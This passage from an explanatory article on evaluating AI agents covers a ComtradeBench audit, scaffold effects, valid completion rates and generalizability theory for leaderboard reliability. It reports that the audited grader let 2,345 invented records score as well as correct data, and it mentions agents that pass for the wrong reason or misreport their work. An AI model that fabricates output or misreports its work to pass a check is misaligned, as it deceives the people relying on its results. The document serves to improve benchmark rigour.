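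The script's 96.8 shows that the tasks are solvable. The original release also took it as confirmation that the benchmark was well calibrated, but it suggests that the models were adding very little. The models mostly filled in the query, while the scaffold made all five decisions that the faulty service was designed to test: when to retry, how far to page through the data, which duplicates to remove, which summary rows to drop and when to submit.

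The release already notes that the loop retries failed requests by itself, so the two tasks about failed requests tested whether the model's log mentioned the retries. Kimi got 12 of the 15 points for robustness on these tasks with a longer context window but 0 with a short one, because the record of the retries had dropped out of its context before it wrote the log.

The grader had a separate fault. According to the release, the largest part of the grade was for including every expected row with the correct values. The audit found that the code only compared the number of rows with the number the agent reported. On a task with 2,345 records, the correct data scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did 2,345 invented records. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648. On a smaller task, correct data with a contradictory report lost about 0.4 points.

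This grader even produced a false finding in the paper's own results. A registered prediction was that escalating faults would harm agents more than constant faults of the same average strength. GPT-5's scores confirmed it by a margin of 0.011, but the data GPT-5 submitted was equally correct in both conditions. The whole difference came from parts of the grade unrelated to the data.

### Changing the scaffold and the grader

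The audit defines three levels of scaffolding:

- **Production scaffold:** the code makes all five decisions.
- **Half-scaffold:** the code handles paging and writes the final file, while the model decides whether to retry or skip a page after a fault.
- **Slim scaffold:** the model makes every decision and also has to write out the cleaned records itself.

The new grader compares the submitted records with the true ones. It uses the $F_1$ score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of submitted records that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true records that the agent submitted):

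$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Seven models then did the task with duplicate records, five times in the production scaffold and five times in the slim one. Both graders scored every run. In the production scaffold, every model got 0.987 from the old grader and a perfect 1.000 from the new one. The table shows the scores in the slim scaffold.

| Model | Slim scaffold, old grader | Slim scaffold, new grader |
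|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Replacing only the grader left every model tied. In the production scaffold, all seven submitted exactly the same file, so an accurate grader gave each a perfect score for work the scaffold had done. Replacing only the scaffold separated the models, but the old grader scored them wrongly. It gave GPT-5's perfect records 0.18 less than Sonnet's, which were also perfect, and gave Llama 0.523 for submissions with nothing right in them. Each fault hid the other, which may be why neither was noticed sooner.

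The task is small, though, and most of the true scores in the last column are either perfect (four models) or zero (two models). A larger run of eight models in the slim scaffold, on five tasks with ten seeds per task, gives a better idea of the differences.

| Model | Average $F_1$ | Worst of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.000 |
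| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen had come within 0.3 points of the leaders on the original leaderboard, but here it never submitted a valid file. The audit also emphasises the worst runs, where the small Haiku model looks much safer than GPT-5. That comparison is fragile because GPT-5's worst score comes from a single run out of 50. Haiku still does better on a steadier measure, the average of the worst fifth of runs, scoring 0.799 to GPT-5's 0.720.

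GPT-4o's failures reveal behaviour that the production scaffold had masked. In all 30 runs of the duplicates task, GPT-4o began by requesting page 0 from a service that starts at page 1. The service rejected the request with a message that carried the same retry flag as a temporary fault. In 14 runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and then solved the task perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the same request between four and nine times, gave up and submitted an empty file, acknowledging that it couldn't get the data. Whether a model notices that a retry is pointless is a real difference in behaviour, even if the flag was misleading.

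### Limits of the repair

The two zeros at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about the models' decisions. In the half-scaffold, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records, the same as GPT-5 and Sonnet. In the slim scaffold, it fetched rows but then submitted an empty file, so its zero reflects a failure to retype the records. The six models that scored above zero range from 0.610 to 0.974. That range is a fairer measure of how far apart the models are, though these scores also reflect some typing failures.

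Having to write out every record made one 750-record task meaningless as a test. Each record takes about 54 tokens, so a full answer would need around 40,000, but the limit was 6,000 for ordinary models and 12,000 for reasoning models. No model could have scored above 0.46, and the best scored 0.127. The averages exclude this task.

The half-scaffold avoids the typing, but the one decision it leaves to the model, whether to skip a page, was uninformative at first. Three models never skipped a page in 120 runs, because retries had no penalty. A later version of the test limited each run to eight requests, and cut that limit by three partway through the runs with escalating faults. The models then skipped 38 times, and the fraction of the data they recovered was 0.05 to 0.09 lower when the limit was cut.

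A script that always retries lost 0.096, more than any model, so this result may not reflect judgment under pressure. With only five requests for five pages, each fault means one fewer page whether the agent retries or skips. With four requests to spare, the loss almost disappeared because the choice hardly mattered. A test of this decision can only distinguish models at some request budget between those two, and running a few simple scripts first is an easy way to find it.

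The intervention also covers only one stylized domain, trade-data extraction. Nobody has yet shown that developers can hand the decisions back to the model on someone else's benchmark without changing the task. More generally, even a slim scaffold limits how a model can reach a solution. *CORE-Bench*, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, has the same models running in several scaffolds, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the scaffold changed how they approached a task. With the best scaffold chosen for each task, both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could solve every task. The paper concludes that scaffolds limit the available routes to a solution, while models determine how well an agent uses those routes.

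### Do other benchmarks have the same problem?

The grading fault seems to be uncommon. The audit classified the graders of nine benchmarks, running four on prepared answers and reading the code of the rest. Only ComtradeBench's grader checked form and self-report alone. Six graders, including those of SWE-bench and τ-bench, mainly check the outcome. ToolBench relies on a language model's judgment with no correct answer to compare against, so a convincing fabrication could pass.

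Benchmark designers can test for this before running an agent. Before accepting a task, *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research work, grades an empty submission, which should score near zero, and a fabricated one, which should score clearly below real attempts. ComtradeBench's original grader would have failed both checks.

τ-bench passed the audit's version of this test. A recorded success got full marks when the authors replayed it, and zero once they had corrupted a single database entry. Even so, an agent that does nothing at all passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent that returns nothing passes although it can't look up information or interpret ticket rules.

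The audit also ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. These scaffolds differ in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the tool-calling scaffold ends the run if the model sends a malformed call, while the "react" scaffold lets it continue. The table shows how many of 15 retail tasks each model passed.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
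| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in one scaffold and comes last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each. Sonnet passed 11 tasks in its tool-calling run, then 13 when the run was repeated with nothing changed. The largest difference between scaffolds is four tasks, and none of the comparisons is statistically significant. The scaffold accounts for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%, and nearly all the rest comes from the tasks and chance. Haiku, one of the models tested, also simulated the customer.

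The audit counts these results as a failure of ownership and would accept τ-bench scores only as descriptions of agent systems. That may be right, but this experiment doesn't establish it, because scores can change between scaffolds for other reasons, such as the format of the tool calls, even if the model makes every decision in all of them. Settling the matter would require listing who makes each decision in each scaffold, then making a controlled change like the one on ComtradeBench.

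### Unfinished runs and wrong answers

An agent can fail by finishing with a wrong answer or by never finishing properly, and most scores treat these the same. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues separate them with a valid completion rate. A run is valid if it ends normally and leaves something that the grader can process, whether or not it is correct. In software repair, for example, the agent has to stop normally and leave a patch that the grader can apply. The rate is the share of all attempts that are valid. Over $n$ attempts,

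$$\text{VCR} = \frac{N_1V_1 + N_2V_2 + \dots + N_nV_n}{n},$$

where $N_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ ended normally, and $V_k$ is 1 if the grader could process the result. Otherwise they are 0.

The study ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in four scaffolds, with four attempts at every task. It used six benchmarks, two of which DeepSeek could not attempt because they require images. These are some of the results for the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified and for ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spanning several simulated days.

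| Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Valid completion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek in Codex | 99.4% | 36.1 |
| SWE-bench | Kimi in Codex | 39.4% | 10.6 |
| SWE-bench | Kimi in OpenCode | 95.0% | 48.9 |
| ClawMark | Kimi in Codex | 100.0% | 12.0 |
| ClawMark | Kimi in OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 |
| ClawMark | Kimi in DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 |

Almost all of DeepSeek's failures on SWE-bench were wrong patches. Kimi in Codex mostly failed to finish properly, and its score of 10.6 more than quadrupled in OpenCode, so the Codex score is a poor measure of how well it repairs software. MiniMax in Codex is an even clearer example. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents pick from a library of skills to produce documents and other files, it averaged 36.4 out of 100 overall but about 95 in the runs it completed validly, which were just over a third of the total.

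A high completion rate can also be misleading. On ClawMark, Kimi scored 12 in Codex although it finished every run normally. It used about 0.17 million tokens per attempt, compared with 3.2 million in OpenCode, which suggests that it usually stopped long before the work was done. Zhang and colleagues looked for runs in which Kimi's reasoning included a plan to act but no action or message followed. These made up 40.5% of its runs in Pi, where it also scored 12, but only 6.75% in Codex. In both scaffolds, these runs scored nearly the same as the others, so this failure cannot be the main explanation for the low scores.

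Some unfinished runs still contain good work. On SWE-bench, 25 runs fixed the problem and then ended abnormally. Kimi in DeepAgents earned about 17 of its 58.7 points on ClawMark in runs that did not end properly. Discarding these runs would underrate the model's work, though a company might reasonably want an agent that also stops cleanly.

The completion rate doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold caused the failures. On LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with very long contexts, Kimi had 154 failures that looked like timeouts in 300 attempts in Pi, and none in Codex. Kimi can therefore finish those tasks, but Pi doesn't make every model fail, since DeepSeek's completion rate there was 98%.

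To find such pairings, the study calculates interaction residuals. Let $v_{m,h}$ be the completion rate of model $m$ in scaffold $h$, and let a dot stand for an average over all models or all scaffolds. The residual is

$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}.$$

Across all six benchmarks, Kimi averaged 77.2% over the scaffolds, Pi averaged 81.0% over the models, and the overall average was 79.0%. If the model and scaffold effects simply added, Kimi in Pi would score 79.3%. It scored 87.9%, a residual of about +8.7 points. The residuals were +7.9 for MiniMax in OpenCode and −5.1 for Kimi in DeepAgents. All three are too large to be easily explained by variation between tasks.

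These averages can hide large effects that cancel out. Kimi in Codex has an overall residual of only +0.1, but it scores 17.6 points below expectation on SWE-bench and 14.4 above on LOCA-Bench.

A residual also depends on how other models did in the same scaffold, so it is easy to misread as a measure of how well one model suits that scaffold. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek completed 99.4% of its runs in both DeepAgents and OpenCode, but its residuals were +19.8 and −11.5 because the other models did badly in DeepAgents and well in OpenCode. A model that completes nearly every run has no room to improve with a good scaffold, so it can get residuals like these even when nothing is wrong with the pairing.

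OpenCode was the best general choice of scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They expressed the points each model earned in valid runs as a percentage of what it earned in its best scaffold on the same benchmark. Averaged over benchmarks and models, OpenCode reached 87.5%, followed by Pi at 77.1%, Codex at 73.6% and DeepAgents at 64.2%. OpenCode stayed first when they removed any one model or benchmark, but the order of the others changed. Qwen, however, did slightly better in Codex than in OpenCode.

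Scores can differ widely even when almost every run finishes properly. On VitaBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, every combination completed at least 98% of its runs, but success rates ranged from 23% to 51%. The completion rate also doesn't show whether a run succeeded for the wrong reason or whether the agent's report was false. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking each recorded pass against the run's log, the grading code and repeated runs. These checks are meant to catch passes that the benchmark's own grader cannot reproduce, and agents that passed but misreported what they did.

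## How does generalizability theory divide the variance of a score?

Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from lasting differences between the people tested and how much comes from the conditions of the test. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the essay topic and the teacher who marks it, and some pupils do better with certain topics or markers. An agent's score depends on the model, the task and the scaffold in much the same way, so nearly all of the mathematics also applies to agents.

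Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as a true score plus a single error, $X = T + E$. Generalizability theory has a separate error for each source, $X = T + E_1 + E_2 + \dots$ (*Introduction to Generalizability Theory*, slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), 2025). Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) worked out the case with two sources in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*. In 1972 they and Harinder Nanda published the book that defined the field, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Brennan (2001) later wrote another book on the theory. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, recommends a 1989 article by Shavelson, Webb and Rowley for beginners.

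### Objects, facets and universe scores

The object of measurement is whatever the investigator wants to compare, such as models. A facet is a set of similar conditions under which the measurement could have taken place, such as tasks or scaffolds. These roles can change, so a company ranking scaffolds could use the same data and treat the models as a facet.

An object's universe score is its average over every condition that the investigator would accept. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the 1972 book's definition, "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". Nobody can observe this score directly. Investigators may also differ in which conditions they accept. In an example of Brennan's, one researcher wants essay markers with a doctorate in English and another wants high-school teachers. One reader of a leaderboard may care how a model performs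 in any current coding scaffold, while another may care only how it performs in Codex. The same results can be good evidence about one of these universe scores and poor evidence about the other.

A generalizability study, or G study, collects data to estimate how much each facet contributes to the scores. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with twice as many tasks, before anyone runs it.

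### Models by tasks

In the simplest crossed design, every model attempts every task. In this invented table, each of three models attempts each of four tasks ten times, and each cell shows the number of passes.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Model B | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Model C | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

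The theory writes the score of model $m$ on task $i$ as a sum of four parts:

$$X_{mi} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_{mi}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_m$ is how far the model's own average lies above or below it, and $\nu_i$ is the same for the task. The remainder, $\nu_{mi}$, combines chance with any special fit between this model and this task. For example, Model A's 8 passes on Task 1 are 5 + 2 + 3 − 2. Model A is the strongest model and Task 1 is the easiest task, so the first three terms add up to 10. Model A passes 2 fewer times than that, and Model B does better on this task.

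The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of a single score:

$$\sigma^2(X_{mi}) = \sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{mi}.$$

Each term on the right is a variance component. The variance of the three models' averages would overestimate $\sigma^2_m$, because with only four tasks, even equally good models would get different averages. The usual correction uses mean squares.

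For the models, we add up the squared distances of their averages from 5, multiply by the number of tasks, and divide by one less than the number of models, which gives 4 × (4 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 16. For the tasks, the same calculation with models and tasks swapped gives 3 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 3 = 20. The squared remainders add up to 12, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 gives 2.

Each mean square has an expected value, its average over many repetitions, that can be written in terms of the variance components. Setting the observed mean squares equal to their expected values and solving gives estimates of the components.

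| Source | Mean square | Expected value | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | $\sigma^2_{mi} + 4\sigma^2_m$ | (16 − 2) / 4 = 3.5 |
| Tasks | 20 | $\sigma^2_{mi} + 3\sigma^2_i$ | (20 − 2) / 3 = 6 |
| Remainder | 2 | $\sigma^2_{mi}$ | 2 |

### Negative estimates

A variance can't be negative, but this subtraction sometimes gives a negative estimate. If GPT-5 had scored 40% in the HAL Generalist scaffold, as in the earlier hypothetical, it would have overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.5 there. The mean square would then be 64 for the models and 196 for the interaction, so the estimated model component would be (64 − 196) / 2 = −66.

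So the two models' averages differ by 8 points, which is less than an interaction of that size would typically produce between two equally good models. The table therefore contains no evidence that one model is better across scaffolds. Simply dividing up the observed variance hides this, because it still attributes 16 of the 165 units to the model.

Shavelson and Webb attribute negative estimates to either chance in small samples or a wrong statistical model. The 1972 book suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero and using that zero in later calculations. This is practical but biases the results. Bayesian methods avoid the problem by allowing only non-negative values from the start.

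### Rankings and absolute scores

A leaderboard averages scores over many tasks. With $n_i$ tasks, this divides the task-related variance components by $n_i$, but how much error remains also depends on how people use the score.

If they only want to rank the models, the difficulty of the tasks doesn't matter, because every model faced the same ones. An easy set raises all the averages equally. The relative error variance therefore includes only the interaction:

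$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5.$$

If they want to know how many tasks of this kind a model can do, an easy set does mislead them. The absolute error variance includes task difficulty as well:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} = \frac{6 + 2}{4} = 2.$$

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, makes the same distinction between components that change the rank order and components that shift all scores up or down.

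Each kind of error has its own reliability coefficient, which compares the variance of the universe scores with that variance plus the error. For ranking, the generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\delta} = \frac{3.5}{3.5 + 0.5} = 0.88.$$

For absolute scores, the dependability coefficient $\Phi$ uses $\sigma^2_\Delta$ instead and comes to 3.5 / 5.5 = 0.64. The same twelve numbers are fairly reliable for ranking the models but much less reliable for estimating how well any one of them performs in absolute terms.

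*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) describes $E\rho^2$ as approximately the correlation expected between the results of two such tests, each with its own random sample of tasks. Raising the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more tasks, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

### Adding scaffolds

With scaffolds as another facet, the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ on task $i$ is the sum of an overall average and seven other parts, each with its own variance component.

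| Component | What it measures | Can it change the ranking of models? |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2_m$ | How much models differ on average | It is the difference one wants to rank |
| $\sigma^2_h$ | How much scaffolds raise or lower all models | No |
| $\sigma^2_i$ | How much tasks differ in difficulty | No |
| $\sigma^2_{mh}$ | How much some scaffolds suit some models | Yes |
| $\sigma^2_{mi}$ | How much some tasks suit some models | Yes |
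| $\sigma^2_{hi}$ | How much some scaffolds suit some tasks | No |
| $\sigma^2_e$ | Everything else, including chance | Yes |

The last column follows from subtraction. Take two models, $m$ and $m'$, in the same scaffold, and leave the tasks aside for a moment. The difference between their scores is

$$(\mu + \nu_m + \nu_h + \nu_{mh}) - (\mu + \nu_{m'} + \nu_h + \nu_{m'h}) = (\nu_m - \nu_{m'}) + (\nu_{mh} - \nu_{m'h}).$$

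The scaffold's main effect, $\nu_h$, appears in both scores and cancels when they are compared, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The interaction terms belong to different model-scaffold pairs, so they remain, and a large enough difference between them reverses the models' order.

Mean squares work here too. With $n_h$ scaffolds and $n_i$ tasks, the estimate for the models is

$$\hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mh} - MS_{mi} + MS_e}{n_h n_i}.$$

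Both subtracted mean squares contain the residual, so subtracting them removes it twice, and the last term adds it back once. An exercise in Brennan's introduction has 100 people, five essay items and six raters. The mean square for people is 6.20, their interactions with raters and items have mean squares of 0.26 and 1.60, and the residual is 0.16. The estimated variance component for people is (6.20 − 0.26 − 1.60 + 0.16) / 30 = 0.15.

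This estimate combines four mean squares, so it includes the sampling error of all of them. Shavelson and Webb consider unstable estimates the theory's Achilles heel, and the component for the objects of measurement, which matters most, is usually among the least stable. They report simulations by Smith in which estimates of that component had large errors unless the study had at least 800 observations, and stable estimates for the facets needed at least eight conditions of each.

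Agent studies rarely have eight scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran five models in four scaffolds on four benchmarks to test whether a model's measured safety is consistent across scaffolds and benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The paper concludes that the reliability could be anywhere from close to zero to very good.

In school testing, the choice of rater often matters little. Brennan analyses a Californian science test in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), in which three raters scored each student on five practical tasks. The variance component for the student-task interaction was 0.493, compared with 0.298 for students and zero for the student-rater interaction. Reliability was 0.73 with five tasks and three raters (15 marks per student), and would rise to 0.82 with ten tasks and one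 rater (10 marks). Scaffolds probably can't be treated as interchangeable in the way these raters can, because the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra changed so much between OpenHands and PI.

### Three kinds of reliability

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to define three coefficients for agent leaderboards. The following example applies them to invented variance components.

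| Component | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Model, $\sigma^2_m$ | 0.60 |
| Scaffold, $\sigma^2_h$ | 0.20 |
| Model-scaffold, $\sigma^2_{mh}$ | 0.30 |
| Model-task, $\sigma^2_{mi}$ | 0.90 |
| Scaffold-task, $\sigma^2_{hi}$ | 0.90 |
| Residual, $\sigma^2_e$ | 3.29 |

The standard statistical model for pass-or-fail results fixes the residual at $\pi^2/3$ in advance, so these numbers are on that model's scale, not in percentage points. Task difficulty is missing because none of the three coefficients uses it.

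**Model reliability** shows how well a ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new scaffolds:

$$E\rho^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mh}}{n_h} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_h}}.$$

With one scaffold and 50 tasks, the three error terms are 0.90 / 50 = 0.018, 0.30 / 1 = 0.300 and 3.29 / 50 = 0.066. They add up to 0.384, so the reliability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.384) = 0.61. If the effects follow normal distributions, ranking models by these scores puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

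**System reliability** applies when the object of measurement is a model together with its scaffold. Everything that makes one combination better than another now counts as signal, including the scaffold's main effect and its fit with the model:

$$E\rho^2_{\text{system}} = \frac{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_h + \sigma^2_{mh}}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_h + \sigma^2_{mh} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi} + \sigma^2_{hi} + \sigma^2_e}{n_i}}.$$

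The signal is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 1.10. With 50 tasks, the error is (0.90 + 0.90 + 3.29) / 50 = 0.102, and the reliability is 1.10 / 1.202 = 0.92. The same kind of leaderboard can therefore compare finished products very reliably but compare the models inside them only moderately well. Hardy and colleagues found that reliability on real leaderboards was lower for models than for systems on every benchmark.

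**Inter-scaffold reliability** measures how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks:

$$\rho_{\text{inter}} = \frac{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i}}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \sigma^2_{mh} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i}}.$$

With 50 tasks, the signal is 0.60 + 0.018 = 0.618 and the error is 0.30 + 0.066 = 0.366, so the coefficient is 0.618 / 0.984 = 0.63.

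The model-task component counts as signal here because both scaffolds use the same tasks. If those tasks favour one model, they favour it in both scaffolds, which increases the agreement between scaffolds. The formula has the same form as one for the agreement between two essay markers, and Brennan warns that such figures are almost always too high as estimates of how reliable a person's score is. With 50 tasks, the inter-scaffold reliability (0.63) is only slightly higher than the model reliability (0.61). With five tasks, the same components give 0.45 and 0.35.

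### Why more tasks stop helping

In the formula for model reliability, a larger $n_i$ reduces two of the error terms but leaves $\sigma^2_{mh}/n_h$ unchanged. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mh}/n_h}.$$

With one scaffold, this ceiling is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67. Adding tasks without limit would raise the reliability by only 0.06 over its value with 50 tasks. The extra tasks would give a more precise comparison of the models in that scaffold, including any advantages they have only there.

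Adding scaffolds reduces the remaining term. If each model tries the same 17 tasks in three scaffolds, it makes 51 runs instead of 50. The error terms are 0.90 / 17 = 0.053, 0.30 / 3 = 0.100 and 3.29 / 51 = 0.065, for a total of 0.217. The reliability is 0.60 / 0.817 = 0.73, which is higher than one scaffold could reach with any number of tasks.

| Scaffolds | Tasks in each | Runs per model | Model reliability |
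|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | 0.67 |
| 3 | 17 | 51 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 0.81 |
| 3 | No limit | No limit | 0.86 |

The row with ten scaffolds shows that trading tasks for scaffolds can go too far, since five tasks are too few to average out the models' strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks. For a fixed number of runs, the error is smallest when the ratio of tasks to scaffolds equals $\sigma^2_{mi}/\sigma^2_{mh}$. Here that ratio is 3 to 1, or about 12 tasks in four scaffolds, which is hardly better than 17 in three. The calculation ignores the work of setting up each extra scaffold, which may well determine how many to use in practice.

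Classical test theory does not predict the ceiling. Its Spearman-Brown formula predicts that doubling the length of a test changes a reliability of $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$. Doubling the 50-task leaderboard to 100 tasks would therefore give a reliability of 0.76, but the table gives 0.64. The prediction is too high because the formula treats all error as one kind and assumes that doubling the number of tasks halves all of it.

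### Fixed and nested facets

So far, the scaffolds have been a random facet, meaning a sample from a larger set that the investigator cares about. A facet is fixed if the investigator cares only about the conditions used. For someone who will use only one scaffold, a model's fit with that scaffold is part of what they want to know, so $\sigma^2_{mh}$ counts as signal instead of error. In the invented example, the reliability of the ranking with 50 tasks rises from 0.61 to 0.90 / 0.984 = 0.91.

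The data are the same, but the claim is narrower. Multiplying 0.91, the reliability of the ranking within the scaffold, by 0.67, the ceiling, gives 0.61. Adding tasks can raise only the 0.91. Brennan uses the same multiplication to explain why standardizing a test can make it more reliable but less valid. If an investigator fixed every facet, all error would disappear by definition, a result Brennan considers absurd.

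Investigators often fix a facet without noticing. A leaderboard that runs all its models in one scaffold has fixed the scaffold, and repeating the runs will not reveal the problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes this point about language models used as raters. Effects specific to one prompt and model recur in every run, so agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

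One facet is nested in another when each condition of the second has its own conditions of the first, as when each benchmark has its own tasks. Nesting tasks in this way is unavoidable and harmless. Nesting is more serious when a benchmark has a scaffold that nobody uses elsewhere, because the data can't separate the scaffold's general effect from its fit with that benchmark. Brennan recommends crossed G studies for this reason. The results of a crossed study can also predict how a nested design would perform, but a nested study can't separate the components needed to plan a crossed one.

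The error is larger still when scaffolds are nested in models, meaning that every vendor's model runs only in the vendor's own scaffold. Hardy and colleagues note that main effects cancel only when the objects share the same conditions, so the scaffold's main effect no longer cancels when two models are compared. In the invented example with 50 tasks, the error grows to 0.20 + 0.30 + (0.90 + 0.90 + 3.29) / 50 = 0.602, and model reliability falls from 0.61 to 0.50. This assumes that scaffolds are matched to models at random. Vendors tune their scaffolds to their own models, so the real error could be larger or smaller.

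### What the theory assumes

The formulas treat the tasks and scaffolds in a study as random samples from unlimited sets. Brennan concedes that this is "seldom if ever literally true" but considers it a useful idealization. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that test makers almost always pick their items by expert judgment. She also argued that random sampling requires some way to list the whole population, at least in principle. Nobody has a list of all possible software-repair tasks or scaffolds.

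Shavelson and Webb answer with exchangeability, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The conditions in the study need only be ones that could be swapped for others outside it without changing the expected results, even if they aren't a literal random sample. This seems sound for new tasks written by the same people under the same rules, but it is less convincing for scaffolds. Two general-purpose coding scaffolds may be exchangeable, but Claude Code isn't exchangeable with other scaffolds when one of the models is Claude, and next year's scaffolds may differ from all of this year's.

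Hardy and colleagues say that their tasks represent others the same benchmark's makers might have produced, and that their scaffolds represent other contemporary scaffolds. They add that good generalization to similar tasks does not show that a benchmark represents real-world use. The theory does not specify how wide the universe of generalization should be. A benchmark made of slight variations on one task would have a small model-task component and high reliability, but Brennan advises against narrowing the universe this way because it also limits the conclusions the scores can support.

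Reliability, like the shares of variance, depends on which models are compared. A leaderboard of only the strongest models might have a model component of 0.20 instead of 0.60. If the other invented components stayed the same, reliability with one scaffold and 50 tasks would fall from 0.61 to 0.34, even though each score would be as precise as before.

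## How are the shares estimated from incomplete leaderboards?

The calculations with mean squares need a complete table, in which every model runs in every scaffold on every task. Public leaderboards are far from complete, partly because agent runs are expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues analysed include 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but only 209 of the 702 possible pairs. Eleven of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models ran in at least one of two scaffolds, but only one model ran in both.

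Missing model-scaffold pairs make simple averages misleading. Suppose a strong model scores 70% in scaffold X and 75% in scaffold Y, while a weak model scores 45% in Y and never runs in X. X then averages 70% and Y averages 60%, even though the only model that ran in both scored higher in Y.

Pass-or-fail outcomes cause separate problems for analysis of variance. A model that already passes 95% of its tasks can gain at most 5 points from a better scaffold, while a model at 50% can gain up to 50. Analysis of variance counts that difference as an interaction, even if the scaffold helps both models in the same way. Analysis of variance also assumes that chance variation is the same size at every pass rate, but pass rates vary less by chance when they are close to 0% or 100%.

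Researchers can avoid the gaps by running every combination of model and scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) varied the two independently on a fixed set of tasks, so readers could see each one's contribution directly. Anyone working from a public leaderboard needs a statistical model that can handle missing combinations.

### Crossed random effects

Researchers who study language faced a similar problem decades ago. In a typical experiment, many participants respond to the same words, and both the participants and the words are sampled from much larger groups. Researchers often treated only the participants as a sample, so a result could depend on the words they happened to choose. The psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out this error in 1973 and proposed a test that combined one analysis by participant with another by word. Forster and Dickinson's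 simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, an analysis that treated only the participants or only the words as a sample produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

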